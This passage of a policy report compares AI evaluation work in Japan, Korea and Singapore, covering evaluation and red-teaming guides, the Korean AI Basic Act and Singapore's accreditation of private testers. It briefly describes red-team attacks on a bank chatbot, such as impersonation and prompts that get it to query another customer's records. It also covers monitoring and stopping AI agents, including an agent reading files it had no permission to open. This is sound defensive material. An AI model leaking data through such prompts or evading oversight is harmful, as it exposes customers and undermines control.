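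A standard can also come too early and require a method that researchers are about to replace. In November 2026, nine months after AI 800-3, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposed another statistical model for evaluations with few attempts. In its tests, five attempts per task gave results close to those from 80. If a standard had required the technique in AI 800-3, testers might have had to keep using it even where the newer one worked better.

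NIST tries to avoid this by sorting subjects based on how mature the science is. It considers terminology, security and testing methods ready for standards, while test datasets need more research and explaining a model's decisions needs much more. The zero draft on testing will cover how an organisation should plan and describe its evaluation, but not specific methods. This precaution is sensible, but it means two companies could both follow the standard, use different benchmarks and statistics, and report scores that a buyer could not compare.

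## Evaluation guides from the Japanese and Korean institutes

A methodology guide sets out what a company should examine in its own AI system and how. The company does the testing, pays for it and decides what to do about the results. The Japanese institute mostly publishes such guides and tools for applying them. The guides are voluntary, like NIST's guidelines, and the institute writes them for companies that develop AI models or build them into products.

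A typical reader of these guides is a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Suppose the bank buys access to a language model from a developer and connects the model to its own documents and account records. The bank would learn little from a British or American test of the model about whether the finished chatbot might show one customer another's balance, so it has to find that out itself.

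### The Japanese institute's place in government

The Japanese institute's secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025). IPA is a government agency that works on cyber-security and computing skills. The Cabinet Office and several ministries set the institute's policy direction, and its staff study evaluation methods and standards within that direction. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) contrasts this with Britain, where one organisation makes both policy and technical decisions.

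The institute also helps the economy ministry run the study group that updates the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's general guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The institute's evaluation guide takes definitions and principles from those guidelines, so a company that already follows the guidelines can use the guide as a supplement on testing.

### What the evaluation guide covers

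The Japan AI Safety Institute published its "Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety" in September 2024. It revised the guide in March 2025 to cover systems that handle images, and again in July 2026 to cover AI agents. The latest edition, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), is available only in Japanese, so the newest English version does not cover agents.

The guide is based on six principles: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The institute derives "perspectives", or areas to examine, from these principles. Earlier editions had ten, and the 2026 edition adds "observation and control" of agents, which has two parts.

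| Perspective | Example of what a company should check |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | Does the system refuse to give information useful for crime or terrorism? |
| False information and manipulation | Do its answers agree with the documents it searched? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does an answer change with the user's sex or nationality when it should not? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Does it avoid harm when a user asks for something outside its purpose? |
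| Privacy | Can a user get it to reveal personal information? |
| Security | Do its defences stop inputs designed to override its instructions? |
| Explainability | Can the user see what an answer is based on? |
| Robustness | Does it answer consistently when the wording changes or contains typing errors? |
| Data quality | Is the data accurate, and does the company know where it came from? |
| Verifiability | Do logs and documents let someone reconstruct what happened? |
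| Agents: autonomous behaviour | Can staff notice and stop an agent that drifts from its goal? |
| Agents: outside systems | Can staff see which outside tools an agent used, and cut it off? |

Staff at the Japan AI Safety Institute collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications to revise the guide to cover AI agents, according to the institute's official summary, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド 概要* (2026). They found no agent-specific risks for data quality or verifiability, probably because of how they sorted the risks. Corrupted memory, a data problem, appears in the guide under both security and autonomous behaviour.

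The institute divides safeguards for agents into prevention (limiting an agent's permissions in advance), observation (monitoring what it does) and control (ensuring that a person can stop or correct it). A company should first check the design documents, then run the agent in a realistic environment and test there whether the stop function works. The British institute's incident of July 2026 was mainly a failure of observation, since staff took three days to notice it.

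The guide mostly covers harm to a system's users and to the other systems it connects to. It leaves out most wider effects on society, because researchers have not agreed how to evaluate them.

### From a principle to a test

The privacy perspective shows how much the guide specifies and how much it leaves to the company. Its principle is that companies should obey the law and protect privacy in proportion to its importance. The institute identifies a particular risk in systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), such as the bank's chatbot. These systems search a database and pass the results to a model, which writes the answer. If the database contains personal information, the model may repeat it to the wrong person. One of the guide's sample questions is therefore whether the company controls the output of personal information from the searched material.

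The bank has to turn that question into a test. It could create two fictional customers, log in as the first and ask for the second's balance in a few hundred different ways. A tester might ask directly, claim to be the second customer's spouse, or spread the request over several messages. Any reply containing the second customer's details would count as a failure.

Another sample question is whether a chatbot's answers agree with the documents it searched. A chatbot can pass this test and still mislead customers if the documents are wrong, for example if the bank's database still contains last year's fees. The institute warns about this and advises companies to check that the documents are correct.

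The sample questions contain no pass marks. Some involve a score, such as how offensive an answer is, but the company has to decide what score is acceptable and how many attempts to make.

The institute expects the staff who build or run a system to do most of the testing, and to repeat it during development, before launch and while customers are using the system. It recommends adding experts from inside or outside the company who did not work on the system, because they can be more objective.

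### Red teaming in fifteen steps

The second main guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. The latest edition, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), divides the work into 15 steps:

1. Management decides to hold the exercise.
2. Managers set aside money and staff, and hire an outside firm if they need one.
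3. The red team studies the system and plans the scope and schedule.
4. It prepares the test environment.
5. It confirms whom to alert if something goes wrong.
6. It works out what could go wrong and writes risk scenarios.
7. It turns these into attack scenarios.
8. It carries out the attacks.
9. It keeps records during the attacks.
10. It completes any work that remains after the attacks.
11. It analyses the results.
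12. It drafts a report, which the people affected review.
13. It completes the report and presents it.
14. The company draws up improvements and makes them.
15. The company checks progress and repeats the exercise if necessary.

The planning steps matter a great deal for the bank because it did not build the model. It can inspect its own database and software in detail, which the institute calls white-box testing. With a commercial model, it can usually only send inputs and look at outputs, which is black-box testing. It probably can't check whether the model's training data contained personal information. The developer's terms may also limit the number of queries, and the red team must avoid attacks that could disrupt the service for the developer's other customers.

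The bank must also decide where to test. Attacks on the live chatbot are the most realistic, but they could slow the service or set off alarms. A separate copy is safer, though its results may differ from those of the live system.

In the attack phase, the red team first tries individual prompts and then uses what it learned to attack the whole system. Suppose the bank's model writes database queries to look up a customer's transactions. The institute warns that an attacker may manipulate such queries, so one risk scenario is that a customer gets the chatbot to write a query for somebody else's account. The red team tries this with the fictional customers.

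If the attack succeeds, the bank could restrict the database connection so that it returns only the logged-in customer's records, whatever query the model sends. This is better than adding a line to the model's instructions that forbids queries for other customers' records, because another prompt might get round that line. The team would then repeat the attack to check the repair. This kind of fault is in the bank's own software, so even an excellent government evaluation of the underlying model would not find it.

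### The evaluation tool, data guidance and sector work

The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledged that companies needed specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error to turn the guides into test items and datasets, and that this hindered wider testing. In September 2025 it released a free tool to help, along with the source code and a dataset. Companies can run the tool as it is or adapt the code to their own systems.

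The following month the institute set up a task force of about ten companies, including the telecoms company NTT, to suggest improvements. The task force's summary, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026), describes two ways to fail: releasing unsafe AI, which harms users and the company's reputation, and making AI that is safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it. A chatbot that refused every question about money would pass most tests for harmful output, so the bank should also count how often its chatbot refuses legitimate requests.

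In December 2025 the institute released version 1.01 of a guidebook on managing data quality for AI systems. A month later it published an approach to AI incidents that covers the whole supply chain. This could help the bank, since a fault in its chatbot might come from the model's developer, a software supplier or its own staff.

Sector-specific work is at an earlier stage. In its report on fiscal 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute describes talks between a research team and Canadian specialists about a pilot assessment project in the financial sector. The institute's staff also help run SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, which has set up a joint group on AI in finance. A future standard from that group could give banks more specific requirements than the general guide does.

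### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. Unlike the Japanese institute, it has a role in a law that places duties on companies, the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. Article 12 of the Act allows the science ministry to run an AI safety institute, whose tasks include analysing risks, studying policy, researching evaluation criteria and methods, working on safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries.

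The institute also supports the Act's safety rules for very large models. Under Article 32, a developer whose model took more computing to train than a threshold the government set at 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report the results to the ministry. Because the developer does the assessment, the government needs specialists mainly to advise on methods and judge whether the work is adequate.

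Article 12 therefore gives the institute a reason to write evaluation methods but does not require it to test every important model. The institute does some testing with partners, such as contributing Korean to the international network's multilingual tests. The Act does not specify how much testing the institute does on its own.

### The chatbot in Japan and Korea

The bank's chatbot is a generative AI service, so in Korea the bank must tell customers in advance that they are dealing with AI. It can be fined up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) if it does not, although the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Japanese guide has a sample question on whether users can recognise that a reply comes from a language model. The bank can therefore use the same test for both countries by showing the chatbot to ordinary customers and checking that they understand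 what it is.

The differences depend on what else the bank lets the chatbot do:

| Feature of the chatbot | Japanese guide | Korean AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can tell it is AI | Suggested check | Legal duty |
| Answers agree with the bank's documents | Suggested check | No specific test |
| One customer cannot see another's data | Suggested checks under privacy and security | No specific test; privacy law applies |
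| It makes payments or signs contracts | Staff should be able to detect and stop risky actions | Depends on whether the use counts as "high-impact" |
| It decides who gets a loan | High-risk use, so the bank should weigh the law and possible harm | "High-impact", with duties on risk management, explanation, human oversight and records |

For a chatbot that only answers questions, the Japanese guide leads to many more tests than the Korean Act, which requires little beyond transparency. If the bank lets the chatbot screen loan applications, the Korean requirements become much heavier because the Act names loan screening as a high-impact use. The bank would then have to explain results as far as technically possible and put people in charge of oversight. A Japanese bank that followed the guide closely would probably test for much the same things, but it could skip those tests because the guide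 is not binding.

The comparison is uneven because it sets a voluntary guide against a law. A Korean bank could also use the Japanese guide to decide what to test, and a Japanese bank still has to obey privacy and financial law. The model's developer, not the bank, would be responsible for complying with Korea's rules on very large models.

### How far the Japanese institute tests systems itself

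The Japanese institute has done some testing of its own, mostly to improve its guides. Before revising its red-teaming guide in March 2025, it attacked a prototype RAG system and published the procedure and sample reports, according to the guide's web page (Japan AI Safety Institute, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド*, 2024). Kazuaki Nimura, a chief researcher who works on the institute's security and technology activities, also lists a red-teaming study from early 2025. The institute has taken part in the international network's joint tests as well.

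The prototype exercise is closer to what the bank would do than to what the British institute does, because staff wanted to learn whether their procedure worked on a realistic product, not how dangerous a new frontier model was. The institute's report on fiscal 2025 groups its main activities under evaluation methods and guides, standards and certification, international cooperation, and work with industry, with no heading for in-house testing of frontier models. Judged by its output, the institute's core function is writing methods and standards.

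That may change, since the same report lists "Develop in-house capabilities for AI evaluation" among the institute's future directions. This suggests that its capabilities were still limited in March 2026. Writing guides does not give the institute the engineers, computing budget and access agreements with developers that it would need to test frontier models regularly.

### Whether companies use the guides, and use them well

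The public evidence shows interest in the Japanese institute's work more clearly than use of it. About ten companies joined the task force on the evaluation tool, and about 100 people attended a public meeting on it in February 2026. A subcommittee of the communications ministry adopted the institute's survey of known attacks on AI systems as reference material. These facts don't show how many companies have tested a product with the guides, or whether they fixed anything as a result.

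Taguchi and Itoh (2025), professional testers at Ricoh IT Solutions and Mitsubishi Electric, argued in *生成AIを利用するシステムの安全性評価を支援するテスト観点表の提案* that generative AI already had benchmarks and frameworks, but no comprehensive set of viewpoints for writing test cases. They proposed a table of such viewpoints. Their criticism is of the field in general, but it matches the institute's reason for building a tool.

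Even widespread use of the guides would not show that companies had tested well. Two banks might both follow a guide and find that their chatbots leak no customer data, the first after trying 20 prompts and the second after trying 2,000. A chatbot that leaks in 1% of such attempts would have an 82% chance of passing the first bank's test and almost no chance of passing the second's. The first bank's result is therefore very weak evidence that its chatbot does not leak data, but a customer who reads only that the bank followed the guide cannot know this.

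A bank also has reasons to test lightly. It wants to launch the chatbot, and the people who choose the prompts may have built it. Involving independent experts, as the institute advises, would help, but the bank doesn't have to do so.

The best defence of the guides is that they reach companies no government team could test. Even if Japan had a testing team as large as Britain's, it could not examine every chatbot that a bank, hospital or shop connects to its own data. Once the institute has written a guide, another thousand companies can read it at almost no extra cost to the government. A guide can greatly help a company that wants to test properly but does not know how, though it may do little for a careless one.

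Part of that defence is that a small company can give the guide to its own engineers without translating it. Safeguards that work in English may also fail in Japanese, and companies that test only in English could miss this. *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会の取り組み（エージェント）* (Otsuka, Tsukiji and Hasegawa, 2026) describes how researchers in JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese safety and security benchmarks, translated foreign test data, had experts adjust the translations, and compared how real models answered in the two languages.

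The institute could make weak testing easier to spot by asking companies that cite its guides to publish the number of attempts, who made them, what counted as a failure and which perspectives they left out. Anyone could then tell the bank that tried 20 prompts from the one that tried 2,000. Companies could still choose easy prompts or misreport their results, and only an outside evaluator could check for that. The institute notes that some Japanese firms already offer independent evaluations and expects the practice to develop as auditing did in accounting. Its standards staff are helping to develop ISO/IEC 42007, an international framework for checking whether AI systems meet stated requirements.

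## How Singapore is building a market of private AI testers

A company that tests its own AI system can choose easy prompts, and its customers have no way to know. Singapore wants such companies to hire outside testers. The government publishes guidance on testing and introduces companies that use AI to specialist testing firms. Since October 2026 it has also accredited some of those firms through a subsidiary. Private firms, rather than government staff, run the tests in these programmes.

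A hospital that wants to hire a firm to test its AI has to find out which firms are competent. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that companies ask "who can I trust as a tester?" when the government urges them to test their AI.

Some testers share this worry. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says that many testers may only run public question sets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He thinks that this is a useful start, but that a proper test has to fit the client's data, tools and likely attackers. A client without AI specialists would struggle to tell the two kinds of test apart, since both can produce a report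 full of scores.

### Why good testers may stay away

Economists call this kind of problem a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Buyers who cannot judge quality will pay only what an average product is worth to them. If that is less than a good product costs to make, the sellers of good products leave the market.

Suppose half of all testing firms are good and half are poor, and buyers cannot tell them apart. These prices are invented:

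| | Cost to the tester | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good test | S$40,000 | S$60,000 |
| Poor test | S$5,000 | S$10,000 |

A buyer with an even chance of getting a good or a poor tester will pay at most the average value, S$35,000. A good tester would lose S$5,000 on every job at that price, so the good firms leave. Buyers then realise that only poor firms remain, so they pay no more than S$10,000. Nobody sells good tests, even though each one would have left the buyer and tester a combined S$20,000 better off.

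If q is the share of good firms among those a buyer might hire, the most the buyer will pay is

S$10,000 + S$50,000 × q

Good firms stay if buyers will pay at least S$40,000, so q, the share of good firms, has to be at least 60%. An accreditation scheme can help even if it makes mistakes. With six good firms and six poor ones, an accreditor could pass all the good firms and four of the poor ones, and q would be exactly 60%. If it passed only two of the poor ones, q would be 75% and buyers would pay up to S$47,500.

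The example assumes that buyers want to find faults. Accreditation helps much less when a company only wants a report to show its customers, because such a company may prefer a lenient tester even if it knows exactly how lenient the tester is.

It is also uncertain how well the example describes Singapore. Good testers are scarce there, as the theory predicts, but they could be scarce because the work is new and few people know how to do it. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained that testing is costly and complex for companies without specialists or large budgets. High costs can keep buyers away even when they know which testers are good.

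### The regulator, its subsidiary and the safety institute

Three Singaporean bodies work on AI testing. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecommunications and media, promotes the digital economy, and publishes the government's guidance on testing AI systems.

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. It maintains free testing software, runs the matching schemes with IMDA, and accredits testing firms. It has about 200 member organisations. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its premier members include IMDA, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the testing firm Resaro.

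The Singapore AI Safety Institute, formerly the Digital Trust Centre, evaluates AI models and takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes. IMDA consulted it on guidance for testing AI agents, but the Foundation handles accreditation. A company in Singapore could therefore have its chatbot tested under a government scheme without dealing with the national safety institute.

### The early tools

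Singapore began with tools for companies to test themselves, and turned to the market for outside testers only in 2025.

| Date | Measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AI Verify framework and toolkit | Companies had no common way to check an AI system |
| June 2023 | AI Verify Foundation | The tools needed outside contributors |
| May 2024 | Project Moonshot | The first toolkit did not suit language models |
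| February 2025 | Global AI Assurance Pilot | Testers had little experience with real applications |
| July 2025 | Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Companies did not know where to find a tester |
| January 2026 | Starter Kit | Buyers and testers had no shared idea of a good test |
| October 2026 | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Buyers could not identify competent testers |

IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission released a trial version of AI Verify. It combines technical tests with checks on how a company manages its AI, based on 11 principles such as fairness, security and human oversight. ZDNET's *Singapore touts need for AI transparency in launch of test toolkit* describes software for fairly simple models, such as one that sorts loan applicants into two groups. A company ran the software on its own system and could show the report to business partners. IMDA stressed that a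 good report did not guarantee a system was secure or free of bias.

The toolkit gave companies a common set of tests, but customers still had to trust the company that ran them. IMDA made the toolkit's code public in June 2023, the month it launched the Foundation, and later mapped the framework to NIST's. In October 2023, IMDA and the Foundation started a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox and published a draft catalogue of tests, according to Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset*.

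Project Moonshot, which followed, is software for testing applications built on language models. It has ready-made questions and supports red teaming. One true-or-false question describes nasi lemak as an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. This is false because nasi lemak is Malay, but a model trained mostly on American text might answer incorrectly. A local test can catch such errors, but someone still has to decide whether they matter for a particular product.

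### What the pilot found

In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, the Foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations using AI applications with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Every application had to be in use or close to it, and had to use a language model or a model that also handles other kinds of data, such as images. The tester had to come from a different organisation. Testers examined the whole application, not just the model inside it. The testing ran from March to May 2025.

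Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outside users. The applications included an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering and software that summarised medical reports. In most cases a person reviewed or acted on the AI's output, which reduces the harm a single error can do.

Participants found it hard to decide what to test. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said that running tests and computing numbers was easy compared with choosing the tests and interpreting the results. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants rarely used ready-made question sets, except to look for harmful content in applications for the public. Most wrote questions for the particular application and often added attacks or simulated unusual situations.

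The same mistake can matter more in one application than in another. An invented answer from a staff help desk wastes somebody's time, while one about a patient's medicine could kill. Risks also vary with language and culture, according to The Korea Herald's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025), which reprints the official announcement. The organisers of the testing recommended involving subject specialists throughout an application's life and checking its intermediate steps as well as its final output.

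People and language models did most of the marking. The organisers accepted that large tests need a model to do the marking, but warned that someone has to check its marks against those of human experts.

These lessons are sensible, but they come from companies that volunteered, and the projects seem to have been small. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the total effort at "hundreds of hours". Even 900 hours would average only about 53 per application. The pilot also could not show whether the testers were accurate, because each application went to a single pair of companies and nobody repeated the tests independently.

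Participants asked for standards to make results comparable, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Joint tests by governments suggest this will be difficult. The first lesson in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* is that small differences in method can greatly affect the results.

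### The Sandbox and a hospital chatbot

IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. A company applies, the organisers introduce it to possible testers, and the two sides negotiate terms. They have up to three months to complete the test and write a case study. The company and the tester keep the results confidential but must publish some details of how they tested. The Sandbox does not supply computers for testing or give regulatory approval. Regulators may observe unless a participant refuses.

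By May 2026 the organisers had counted 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories. That total appears to include the pilot, because Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, counts from February 2025, and the pilot's 17 applications plus the 13 newest cases make 30. If so, the permanent scheme added 13 applications in about ten months.

In one of the newest cases, the testing firm Guardrails AI examined a chatbot at Changi General Hospital. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) describes how junior doctors use it to search their hospital group's guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and dosage. The steps and numbers below illustrate how a tester could apply the pilot's advice to such a chatbot, and are not the hospital's results.

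The tester would start by asking senior doctors which errors are dangerous, since a wrong dose matters far more than a clumsy sentence. The doctors would then help write questions with agreed answers, including some that the guidelines do not cover, where the chatbot should say it does not know.

For each question, the tester would record both the chatbot's answer and the passage it found, because the answer alone would not show what the hospital needs to fix. If the chatbot gives an adult dose for a child because it found the adult guideline, the hospital has to fix the search. If it found the children's guideline and still gave the wrong dose, the fault is in the model or its instructions.

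Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions and makes a dangerous error in 20. A second model acts as judge, catches 18 of those errors and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 safe answers. Doctors then have to read only 67 answers instead of 1,000. But the 933 answers the judge passed include two dangerous errors. If the doctors also checked 100 of those answers at random, they would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two.

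A better check is for the doctors to write errors into answers and see how many the judge catches. If it catches 90 of 100, the tester knows it misses roughly one in ten errors of that kind. The hospital can then decide whether that is good enough or whether doctors should read every answer about doses. This is one reason participants in the pilot needed human experts at every stage.

### The Starter Kit

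The pilot's advice was too general for a buyer to judge whether a particular test was adequate. IMDA therefore turned it into a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The May 2025 draft covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through hostile prompts. IMDA added a fifth risk, bias in decisions, to the final kit it published in January 2026.

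The kit explains which tests suit each risk and how to interpret the results. Project Moonshot provides software for the main tests and reports results with confidence intervals. A buyer can use the kit to question a tester's proposal, for instance by asking why it leaves out data leaks.

On 14 October 2026, IMDA added a kit for testing AI agents. Testers first identify possible errors and unauthorised actions, then design realistic tests, analyse the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testing only the final result would miss an agent that completed its task by reading files it had no permission to open. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, more than 20 companies that use or test AI contributed to the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

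Teo has described an assurance system as having three parts: testing, standards and independent testers. She said in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue* that Singapore is also working with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on a common way to test generative AI.

### Accrediting the testers

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The Foundation planned to open it by the third quarter but launched it on 14 October. The first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

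The Foundation assesses applicants in five areas, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*:

- **Technical ability.** The Foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit.
- **Good standing.** The firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- **Finances.** It has to be financially sustainable.
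- **Operations.** It has to have the capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope.** Its declared services have to match what it can do.

Only the first area, and to some extent the track record, helps a buyer tell a careful tester from a careless one, because a solvent, well-staffed firm can still run generic prompts. The Foundation's public description does not give pass marks, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the technical check is.

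Accreditation also covers only particular skills. Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that it does not mean a firm can do every kind of test. It lasts 12 months, which is sensible because testing methods date quickly. Accreditation does not certify the systems that a firm tests, and the Foundation warns that a test does not cover changes a company makes to its system afterwards.

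The Foundation charges no fees, which makes it easier for small firms to apply. Low-quality firms also lose little by applying, so the scheme depends on the Foundation's willingness to reject applicants. All five accredited firms had expressed interest in May, along with Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young. It is not public whether those three applied.

The AI Verify Foundation already knew all five accredited firms. AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan had carried out nine of the Sandbox's 13 newest tests, and the Foundation's page on the Sandbox quotes PwC, among other testing firms, on what it had learned. The Foundation could therefore draw on experience of their work, which is better evidence than an application form. But the scheme has not yet accredited a firm new to the Foundation, so it has not shown that it can identify good newcomers.

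### Whether a market exists yet

Singapore has private AI testers, a few dozen completed tests and now a list of accredited firms. Showing that it has a market would also take evidence that companies pay the full price and return for another test without a government introduction. No prices or figures for repeat business are public.

The company that uses the AI pays any testing fee. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation introduce companies to testers for free, and some testers worked without pay to gain experience and meet future customers. According to the Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the organisers were "working towards" paying part of the testers' fees, with preference for tests done in Singapore. A subsidy could help companies try a first test, but it would make it harder to tell whether they value testing enough to pay full price.

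On 1 December 2026 the Foundation's website still listed the May totals of 30 applications, 14 sectors and 12 places, and there is no published sign of rapid growth. The page may be out of date, and companies could be hiring testers outside the scheme.

Surveys suggest more interest in outside AI testing than purchases do. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells AI assessments, cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after outside validation, but saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to paying for it. BSI started selling tests of language-model applications in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, so at least one established company expects people to pay. Prospects look weaker in developing countries, where Partnership on AI's *Closing the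 Assurance Divide* (2026) lists weak market incentives and scarce skills among the obstacles.

#### When the tested company hires the tester

Each Sandbox participant chooses its own tester and normally pays any fee. A tester that finds embarrassing faults may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. Confidential results make this worse, because outsiders cannot see which testers are lenient with their clients. But a company may let a tester test more thoroughly if nobody will publish the findings.

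An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this arrangement can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

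The Gujarat factories wanted to satisfy a regulator, while a Singaporean hospital has its own reasons to find dangerous errors. The temptation is probably weaker for the hospital and stronger for a company that mainly wants to reassure customers. The Foundation could still borrow one part of the experiment by repeating a small sample of each accredited firm's tests, though it would need clients' permission and some technical staff of its own.

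Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said that accreditation lets testers prove, among other things, that "there is independence", but the published criteria do not mention independence from clients. The Foundation also has a possible conflict of interest, since Resaro is both a premier member and one of the firms it accredited. There is no sign that membership influenced the decision, and Resaro had plenty of relevant experience. A published rule on how the Foundation handles applications from its members would make the result easier to trust.

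### Demand created by law

Singapore does not require companies to hire an accredited tester. Other governments have considered compulsory audits or already require them. In the United States, Illinois has worked on an audit requirement, which brings testers customers, and California has worked on a registry of auditors to help customers choose among them.

A legal duty to get audited and a registry of accredited testers work better together. In the example with invented prices, a company that needs an audit only to satisfy the law would gladly buy the poor test, which the tester could sell for S$6,000 and still make a profit. A duty alone could therefore produce many audits but few good ones. Singapore's accreditation may help careful buyers, but without a duty, other companies can skip testing altogether.

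The European Union requires some high-risk systems to be assessed by an officially designated body before they go on sale. On the day Singapore's accreditation programme opened, BSI launched a service for high-risk biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. BSI is still seeking official designation, so for now it can only help companies prepare. The EU has postponed the relevant rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Any testing firm that had hired staff for the first deadline would have to wait 16 months longer for the work the law was meant to create.

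DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out Britain's plans and considers how government could support a good market for outside assurance. The government that published it has since left office, and its successor may have other priorities. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has begun to accredit firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. BSI was the first, in November 2025. The Singapore Accreditation Council, which is separate from the AI Verify Foundation, opened a similar programme in February 2025.

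Unlike a Sandbox test, this kind of certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing its AI, names someone responsible and keeps records, but the hospital's chatbot may still give a wrong dose. A technical tester could find that error without learning whether the hospital will notice the next one.

Demand can also come from buyers and insurers. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and accredits auditors to use it. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) reports that the company watched it carry out a real audit before granting it full accreditation. That is a demanding check, and Singapore's published criteria mention nothing like it. An insurer that must pay when an agent causes damage also has a financial reason to reject lenient audits, and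 a regulator or industry association may not.

### What an application test leaves out

Testing the hospital's chatbot would reveal almost nothing about whether the model inside it could help someone attack a company's network. The chatbot answers questions from medical guidelines, while the British institute's simulated network attack tests quite different skills. A model that can finish that attack could still fail a test about doses.

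The hospital has also limited what the model can do by giving it instructions, restricting it to certain documents and perhaps adding a filter. A tester who asks the chatbot for help with a cyber-attack and gets a refusal learns something about those limits. An attacker would bypass the hospital's chatbot and use the model directly, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

Private testers could also examine the underlying models, as METR and Apollo Research do, but the Sandbox's rules exclude such tests. Its participants also usually buy access to a model from a developer, so they cannot give a tester a version without safeguards. Thirty well-tested applications might all run on the same few models. A dangerous ability in one model would then affect many of the applications, and testers would not have looked for it.

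Testing an agent can also reveal something about the model it runs on. A tester who checks whether an agent respects its permissions may discover that the underlying model tends to ignore them, which would be useful for the model's other users to know. But the Sandbox keeps results confidential, so they might never find out.

Ng acknowledged in October 2026 that testing individual applications could not deal with some risks, particularly as frontier AI changes cyber-security, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. On the same day IMDA formed a task force of more than 20 experts and industry leaders to study how telecommunications and media companies can defend themselves. The task force plans to report in the first half of 2027, with advice on measures such as dividing up networks so that one weakness does not bring down everything.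 Such measures would reduce the damage from a dangerous model even if nobody in Singapore had tested it.

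## How institutes with different functions share work

Singapore could expand its own safety institute to learn what the frontier models in its companies' chatbots could help an attacker do, or it could rely on a country that already tests frontier models, such as Britain. Japan and Canada have a similar choice. Relying on a partner saves money, but it only works if the partner is able and willing to share what it learns.

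### The International Network

The main forum for this cooperation is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the network at the same summit. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the EU, according to IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published shortly before the network's first meeting.

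In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain became the Network's coordinator for 2026.

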